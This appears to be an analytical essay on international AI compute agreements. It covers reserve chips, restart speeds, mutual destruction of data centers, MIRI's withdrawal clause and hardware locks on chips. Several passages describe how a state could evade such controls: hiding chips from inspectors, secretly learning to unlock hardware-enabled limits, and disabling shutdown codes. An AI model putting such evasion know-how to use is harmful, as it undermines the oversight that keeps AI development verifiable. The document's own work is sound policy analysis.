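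The drawback is that software leaks. He suggests improving security, favoring algorithms that work only at large scale, and designing chips so that frontier software runs badly on anyone else's hardware. He is unsure which approach is safer overall, and he remains sympathetic to *Plan A*.

Davidson also worries about who would win a race after collapse. In the plan's projections, the United States holds 80 percent of the world's compute and China 8 percent before the deal, and by 2040 their shares are 35 and 20 percent. The American lead would shrink from ten to one to less than two to one, and public algorithms would remove most of the lead in methods. If the deal then failed with all the chips intact, China would be much better placed than it is now. The plan proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*, an arrangement to destroy the newest data centers on both sides if the agreement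 fails. Davidson doubts that either government would go through with it.

### Pressure to restart first

Reserves can also help cause the collapse. Davidson points out that if one secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, anyone who feared such a project would be tempted to go first. Even a false rumor of exit can have the same effect.

Suppose A and B each hear a report that the other has begun to restart, and inspectors need three weeks to check it. Compute has grown so much that the race takes only two weeks once a side reaches full speed. The table shows what happens if A did begin restarting on the day of the report and B waits for the inspectors before restarting. All the numbers are invented.

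| | Both need 26 weeks to restart | Both need 2 weeks to restart |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors confirm the report | Week 3 | Week 3 |
| A reaches full speed | Week 26 | Week 2 |
| A finishes the race | Week 28 | Week 4 |
| B reaches full speed | Week 29 | Week 5 |
| Time B has to stop A after the inspectors report | 25 weeks | 1 week |

B loses the race in both cases, so waiting harms B even when the restart is slow. But a slow restart gives B almost six months to negotiate, impose sanctions or sabotage A's data centers. With a two-week restart, B has only a week, and a government that knows this in advance will be reluctant to wait for the inspectors at all.

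The difference between slow and fast restarts matters more if the report of a violation is false. Suppose both sides begin restarting as a precaution, and inspectors take three weeks to clear them. If a restart takes 26 weeks, both sides are still 23 weeks from full speed when they are cleared, and they can stop. If it takes two weeks, both reach full speed a week before the inspectors finish, and the agreement has ended because of a mistake.

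The earlier finding that a quick restart lets a party check a suspicious report before acting holds only when the race is long. If the race took a year instead of two weeks, A would finish in week 54, and B, restarting in two weeks, could wait for the inspectors and still be only three weeks behind. Quick restarts therefore steady a crisis when the race is long compared with the time that checking takes, and make it worse when the race is shorter. Each doubling of compute shortens the race, making it more likely that quick restarts will worsen a crisis.

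Schelling feared a hair trigger because a state could quickly assemble a few bombs. With AI, the danger grows each year as compute grows, even if nobody improves their plans for restarting.

### A party that keeps nothing

The obvious remedy is for everyone to give up their reserves, but a party that did so could lose outright to a rival that kept some. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten imagined a pause in which China eventually starts cheating. In this scenario, even if Americans caught it quickly and went back to full speed, their ten-year lead might have shrunk to two years or to nothing. The commenter made up these figures, but the worry is common among opponents of a pause.

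In one branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. On the assumptions used earlier, those chips could finish the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in about 29 days, while a party with no chips and no site would still be building a site.

MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues work, addresses the wider objection that countries that halt will fall behind others that never joined. It argues that an agreement can work without every country joining, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing can deter and detect outsiders. This is a good answer for countries that must buy chips from the coalition, but a weaker one for China, which makes some of its own chips and would be a leading member that could hide chips it already had.

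A party therefore needs a reserve larger than whatever inspectors might miss, but that reserve could be much smaller than the one *Plan A* would let accumulate. Ten times the secret project's stock would be five million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 percent of the world total in the scenario. If each tenfold cut in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times slower, a race run on that reserve would be about 13 times slower than one run on all 200 million chips. The reserve's advantage over a cheat would be smaller if inspectors did worse. The group expects them to miss 1.5 percent of existing chips, or three million, and a cheat who controlled all of those would have more than half as many chips as the reserve.

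## Rules that limit what each side may hold in reserve

A small reserve protects its owner only if the rival's reserve is small too, so the parties would have to agree on what each may keep. They would also have to agree in advance on what happens to the reserves when someone leaves, because after an exit neither side would have much reason to keep new promises.

### A leaver that keeps nothing

MIRI's proposed withdrawal clause would let a party leave if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests in danger. The clause is *Article XV* on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its wording closely follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it is stricter, requiring twelve months' notice instead of three.

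During those twelve months, the treaty's agency must certify that the departing state will be unable to train or run dangerous AI. Under the agency's supervision, the state transfers its larger chip clusters and advanced chip-making machines to approved recipients abroad or permanently disables them. After the state leaves, the remaining parties may still take "Protective Actions" if they have credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence.

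If every leaver followed these rules, nobody would need a hedge against lawful exit, because a leaver would have nothing left to race with. Leaving would also put a state in a weaker position than staying, since members may keep using existing AI on monitored chips.

The rules are much harder on a state that leaves because its rival has cheated. A note under the clause mentions the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations. If that treaty had contained a clause like Article XV, the United States would have had to prove that it could no longer build the missiles it banned, while Russia kept the ones it was accused of building. Similarly, the victim of a breach of AI limits could not use lawful withdrawal to return to full development.

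A cautious state would therefore still want a hedge, and the treaty leaves it two. One is the ability to carry out protective action, including good intelligence about the rival's sites and the means to disrupt them. A coalition led by the United States and China could use this ability against almost any other country. If either used it against the other, it would be threatening a nuclear power and a fellow member of the Executive Council that governs the agreement.

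The other hedge is the permitted data centers. A government that expelled the inspectors and ignored Article XV would keep every chip it had been using for customers, so a party that feared such an exit by its rival would want a large fleet of chips in use itself.

Inspectors could more easily certify what a country is unable to do than judge what it intends. They could count clusters as they left the country, and Scher and colleagues propose looking for undeclared ones through supply records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections that a party can demand on suspicion. But the researchers, the methods and any hidden copies of model weights would remain in the country. If it quit the limits with a frontier model stored on a single drive, it could run the model as soon as it got chips, so the certificate's value would depend on how well the coalition controlled later chip sales.

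China and the United States would find the terms hardest to accept because they have the most to hand over. A government that had just decided its supreme interests were at stake would have to give much of its chip industry to states it no longer trusted.

### Destroying the newer data centers

In *Plan A*, both sides keep a reserve, but they agree on its size at the start. The AI Futures Project calls this reserve *cold storage*. Everything built after the deal would stand where the rival could easily destroy it, an arrangement the group calls *mutually assured compute destruction*. It would work roughly as follows:

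1. Each side sets aside about as much compute as it had before the deal. In the plan's numbers, the United States holds 80 percent of the total, China 8 percent and other countries 12 percent.
2. Each side builds its new data centers close to the other. In the scenario, the American ones are in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada.
3. The new chips work only while the rival keeps sending them coded "continue" messages.
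4. One side starts an intelligence explosion, shuts out the auditors or goes to war over something else. The other stops its messages and sends troops to take the data centers next door.
5. The staff inside destroy their chips so that the enemy cannot have them. The first side then does the same to the data centers within its own reach.
6. Both sides are left with cold storage.

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, Kokotajlo argued that a world war could easily follow if China had to fire missiles at data centers outside Washington. He hopes seizing buildings in a third country would cause economic damage with far less bloodshed. He recommends using both the codes and the exposed locations, because someone might find a way around the codes, while a building next to a rival's army is hard to fake.

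One of Kokotajlo's co-authors has explained that the sites should be close to the rival because the two sides might fight over distant ones, or one side might manage to defend its own. Governments might also decide that destroying distant sites was too much trouble. The same author would let cold storage improve over the years by adding the weights of models built with costly safety measures, and chips hardwired to run only such a model.

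Under this plan, auditors would watch the working data centers, whose research logs would be public, and make sure that nobody moved newer chips into cold storage. The second task leaves very little room for error. In the scenario, compute grows about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040, and in 2040 the United States has 35 percent of it and China 20 percent. Suppose cold storage equals the 2030 stock and one newer chip in a thousand survives on each side. The surviving newer chips would have more than four times the computing power of cold storage on the American side and 25 times on the Chinese side. The American advantage would fall from the agreed ten to one to about two to one.

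Cold storage also resets only compute. Under the plan's transparency rules, both sides would by then know nearly all of each other's algorithms, and that knowledge can't be taken back. Davidson adds in his Forethought essay that China would probably also have caught up in chip technology. The agreed ratio would then last only until factories replaced the lost chips, so the plan also puts factories and robots within the rival's reach.

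### Whether exposed data centers would keep the peace

The first practical difficulty is finding a host. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when they are sovereign states with their own interests. When Luisa Rodriguez raised the same point in an interview, Kokotajlo answered that other countries could take their place. Mongolia has no AI industry, and it might welcome part ownership of the data centers and the ability to see what happens inside them. Hosts would also gain power over the chips, since they too could destroy them.

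That is a good reason for a country to volunteer, but it also gives a third government the means to start the collapse. Kokotajlo expects complicated negotiations over who may destroy what, and would not want North Korea to have that power.

The rival would also have to act quickly. Davidson imagines a side that leaves the agreement after secretly disabling the shutdown codes, then flies in troops to defend its data centers. Even if the rival won, the side that left might have copied its new model weights before losing the sites, and the stored copy would give it a head start. He suggests keeping each side's forces out of the region around its own data centers.

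More frontier powers would complicate this further. If Europe reached the frontier, some of its data centers would have to be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. Washington would then have to rely on Beijing to destroy part of Europe's compute. In the worst case, China and Europe could break out together.

Friedman doubts the central assumption that vulnerability produces stability. Nuclear forces discourage a first strike because enough of them would survive to retaliate. Exposed data centers are valuable and easy to take, so each side might be tempted to seize or wreck the other's before losing its own, perhaps because of a false alarm. He leaves out the chips in cold storage, which the plan does not expose. A side that struck first would destroy the rival's newer chips but lose its own, and both would fall back on the agreed stock in storage, so it would gain much less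 than it could from a successful nuclear first strike. A government might still be tempted if it thinks it can protect its own sites while attacking the other's.

False alarms are a harder problem. A critic of the AI Futures Project pointed out that both nuclear powers can see on radar whether missiles are in the air. No instrument can similarly show that a dangerous intelligence explosion has begun. Governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree, and a rival could not easily tell a sincere alarm from a pretext. The same critic complained that the plan's only procedure for settling disputes short of destruction is for two presidents to threaten each other.

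A member of the group replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better design. He thought even an unstructured deal would improve on the present situation. Friedman would begin with narrower commitments, such as reciprocal notifications, limited inspections and an outside body to settle disputes. In a crisis, those rules would put at least some steps between a complaint and the loss of the data centers.

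Davidson's biggest worry is that neither side would order the punishment of a rival that left the agreement. Fear of retaliation stops nuclear powers from attacking each other, but here it would stop each side from punishing a leaver, because the punisher would lose its own data centers, chip factories and robots in return. By then, the robots might make up most of the physical economy. Davidson recalls that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to lift export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater pressure against destroying an entire industry.

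Kokotajlo accepts that the cost of destroying the data centers would be huge and thinks it should be. If it were cheap, governments would threaten it over tariffs, whereas at this cost they would do it only to prevent something worse. Rodriguez asked whether governments might find the cost too high and leave the data centers standing when the deal broke down. Kokotajlo granted that they might, for example if a new American president let companies go ahead because they claimed to see a safe path to superintelligence, and other governments did not dare to act. Those governments would then have to hope for the best, he said. But if they held back, they must have thought the danger fairly small, and the world would still have gained several slower years.

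This reply depends on governments judging the danger well and acting in time. Kokotajlo says his greatest concern is regulators approving something dangerous by mistake. A cabinet that believed the danger was grave could also delay action for a week while it argued about the economy. Davidson suggests removing that delay by having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers as soon as they detect a violation, without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but any serious detection error would then destroy both economies' newest compute.

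### Limits built into the chips

A treaty could instead build its limits into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a tamper-resistant processor, fitted beside each AI chip, that would block forbidden work such as a training run above the limit. Changing the rules would require digital signatures from every member of a small group of major powers. Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip without a valid version would lock, so nobody could keep using an old one. A majority of the powers could extend the current version if the group could not agree on a new one.

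A state could not leave such an agreement suddenly. It would have to either make new chips without the extra processor, which takes time and which others would notice, or break the protection on the chips it already had.

The paper's main concern about stability is the second possibility. Suppose A and B have the same number of locked chips, and A spends two years secretly learning how to unlock them while B obeys the rules. When A starts using its chips without limits, B may notice at once and decide to respond, but it still has to learn how to unlock its own chips, and A keeps its lead for as long as that takes. If the agreement had relied on inspections alone, B could have used its chips without limits as soon as it decided to.

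The paper measures the temptation to leave with a simple condition. An agreement holds if:

W × (1 − p) × q < 1

The agreement holds as long as (1 − p)qW is below 1, where W is the value of winning a race compared with the value of cooperating, p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q is the leaver's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. With W at 1.5 and p at 10 percent, q must stay below about 74 percent. Suppose that leaving without preparation gives A a 60 percent chance of winning, and that secret preparation raises it to 80 percent (both figures are invented). The preparation then raises (1 − p)qW from 0.81 to 1.08, which gives A a reason to break the treaty.

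A state that had found a flaw could do further damage by refusing to sign the update that fixed it. The majority could extend the old version to keep everyone's chips running, but then only the state that knew the flaw could evade the rules.

Inspectors have a fair chance of catching chips that were sabotaged in the factory. If they took apart one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips, and a 99 percent chance if there were 5,000. A reserve large enough to matter would contain far more altered chips than that. But if engineers later found a flaw in a laboratory, there would be no altered chips for inspectors to find, and one flaw might let the engineers get past the protection on every chip of the same design. A ban on this research would be hard to enforce, because testing the protection takes the same skills as breaking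 it.

Under these rules, a law-abiding state that prepares to lift the restrictions looks like a cheater, but one that doesn't prepare risks being caught off guard by a real cheater. One solution, inferred from the paper's argument, would be to let every party prepare legally. Each could develop and test a method for unlocking its own chips while the rival's inspectors watch, then keep the method sealed. That would remove the advantage of preparing in secret. But either side could then leave the agreement almost as quickly as under inspections alone, so the locks would add little beyond protection against private companies and criminals.

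The parties could also change what happens to the chips when the rules expire. If the chips lock, the advantage goes to whoever has learned to break the lock. If they unlock, any power can end the limits for everyone by withholding its signature, and the side with more chips starts ahead.

The paper favors inspections alone unless a head start of a few hours could be decisive, which it did not consider particularly plausible in April 2025. The growth of compute in *Plan A* could change that, because by 2040 an intelligence explosion might last only hours. An agreement that either side could leave instantly would then be much more dangerous, and locks that delayed everyone might be worth the risk that one side had learned to bypass them.

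Chip rules might also reduce the damage done by enforcement, which was Davidson's main objection to mutual destruction. One option in the paper is to give major powers a veto over research chips only, while the chips that serve customers follow fixed rules that allow ordinary use and block AI research. A rival that used its veto would then stop the research without closing hospitals or banks. If the fixed rules could not be bypassed, the chips serving customers would also no longer be latent compute. But according to the paper, such rules would likely be very hard to build into early versions. A less damaging veto would also be easier to use over a trade dispute, which Kokotajlo wants to avoid.

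### Declared reserves, restart plans and drills

A more modest approach would let each side hold a reserve openly, within a limit and under inspection. It is unclear whether anyone has proposed a separate cap on idle AI chips, or a duty to publish restart plans and hold exercises. Cold storage comes close to this approach, since both sides would know its size. A cap on all the compute in each country's data centers also comes close. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists such a cap among its ways to preserve a balance of power. Governments could enforce it by tracking chips through the supply chain, without special hardware.

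Nuclear practice offers partial precedents. The United States publicly promised in 1963 to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests, and its crews practiced for them. Inspectors counted Iran's stored centrifuges under the 2015 nuclear deal. The rest of this approach is inference from those cases.

A cap on idle chips alone would do little, because most of the compute that could be used for training is already doing other work. A limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents in storage would hardly constrain a country with ten times as many running at a single site that it could switch to training within weeks. The limit would have to cover the working fleet as well, or require that fleet to run on chips that cannot easily train large models. It should also be set in computing power rather than number of chips, so that an owner could replace old chips with fewer new ones without the reserve shrinking or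 growing.

Checking the store of sealed chips would be simple, but inspectors would have to visit and count them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares physical inspection with chips that report their location remotely. Remote reporting wouldn't work for the stored chips because they would have no power.

A published restart plan would state which sites would restart, in what order, who would give the command and how long each step should take. It would make the threat to respond more believable, since a rival could see that the decision, unlike Kennedy's, would not wait for months of debate. Inspectors could also compare what they saw with the plan. If a company began moving chips or recalling staff in a way the plan did not describe, other governments could ask about that specific activity.

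Publishing the plan has drawbacks. It would show an attacker which transformer or network hub to hit first. A government could also publish a restart time it could not meet, as American officials did with warhead production.

Drills would expose such claims. They suit AI better than nuclear weapons, because a developer can practise a restart without exceeding a limit on training. On the assumptions used earlier for training time, 100,000 H100s would use about 9 × 10^23 FLOP in six hours, just under the ceiling of 10^24 that Scher and colleagues propose. Their rules would already require approval and monitoring for a drill of that size. Staff would wake the chips, load the code, start a run across the whole cluster and shut it down after six hours. Inspectors would measure the time from the order to the start of the run, so they and the owner would learn whether a restart takes two weeks or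 four months.

A six-hour run would miss some of the worst failures in a large run, such as chips that break down one after another or a model that stops improving in its fifth week, because they take time to appear. Inspectors would have to delete the weights afterwards, because a second run of that length on the same model would take its total past the ceiling. The parties would also need to fix the dates long in advance, because a surprise drill during a crisis would look like an exit, and a real exit could begin disguised as a drill.

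A side could declare one reserve and hide another. Its legal stores, staff and drills would give it good reasons to own everything the hidden reserve required. The limit on reserves would therefore have to be large enough that any chips that inspectors were likely to miss would not change which side was ahead.

### Equal reserves or proportional ones

All of these designs except MIRI's leave the parties to decide how to divide the reserve. Suppose that when A and B sign, they have 80 and 8 percent of the world's compute, the American and Chinese shares in *Plan A*. They agree to keep a combined reserve of 880,000 H100-equivalents (an invented figure). By the time the agreement collapses, their shares of working compute are 35 and 20 percent, as the plan projects for 2040, and the collapse destroys everything outside the reserves. The table shows three ways of dividing the reserve and how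 long each side would need for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Rule | A's reserve | B's reserve | A's run | B's run | Who gains ground in the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares at signing (10 to 1) | 800,000 | 80,000 | 18 days | 181 days | A |
| Shares at collapse (1.75 to 1) | 560,000 | 320,000 | 26 days | 45 days | Neither |
| Equal | 440,000 | 440,000 | 33 days | 33 days | B |

Under *Plan A*'s rule, which is based on shares at signing, the collapse turns A's lead of less than two to one into ten to one. B would worsen its own position by destroying A's data centers, so A has less reason to fear that B will do it. Davidson makes this point about China. B's reserve is also too small to answer an exit by A, although A's could easily answer an exit by B. The hedge therefore protects only the side that started ahead, and the other side would see it as a threat.

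With equal reserves, these advantages go to B. The collapse would bring B level with A, and A would hesitate to punish a breach because doing so would give up its lead. A would also have less time to react to a secret breakout by B. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in little more than a third of the time it takes the weaker follower in his main example.

Basing the reserves on shares at the time of collapse removes the reward for triggering a collapse. But each side could enlarge its reserve by building more data centers, which would add to the computing power available for a race if the treaty failed. A would also have to accept a smaller lead than it had when it signed. Negotiators could remove the incentive to build with a treaty timetable that moved the ratio from 10 to 1 toward 2 to 1 in fixed steps, whatever either side built.

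Countries that accept a smaller share don't always stay content with it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed the United States and Britain each, and at the end of 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. Other countries would have a similar complaint about the first rule, because in *Plan A* their combined share of compute grows from 12 to 45 percent by 2040, and a collapse would return it to 12.

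A collapse would destroy more than computing power. The critic of the AI Futures Project who compared AI with missile radar thought that China might trigger the destruction on purpose, because its economy might depend less on AI chips than the American one. Davidson reached the opposite conclusion, but both could be right, since China could lose less output than the United States but more of its place in the race. Its decision would then depend on whether its leaders expected a race or a long economic contest to follow.

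Hidden chips would matter less under the 10 to 1 rule than under equal reserves. If B concealed 100,000 H100-equivalents under the 10 to 1 rule, it would more than double its reserve, but its run would still take 80 days to A's 18. With equal reserves, the same chips would give B 540,000 to A's 440,000, and B would finish its run in 27 days, six days before A. A could therefore tolerate fairly loose inspections under the 10 to 1 rule, but with equal reserves it would need inspectors who could find a single hidden data center.
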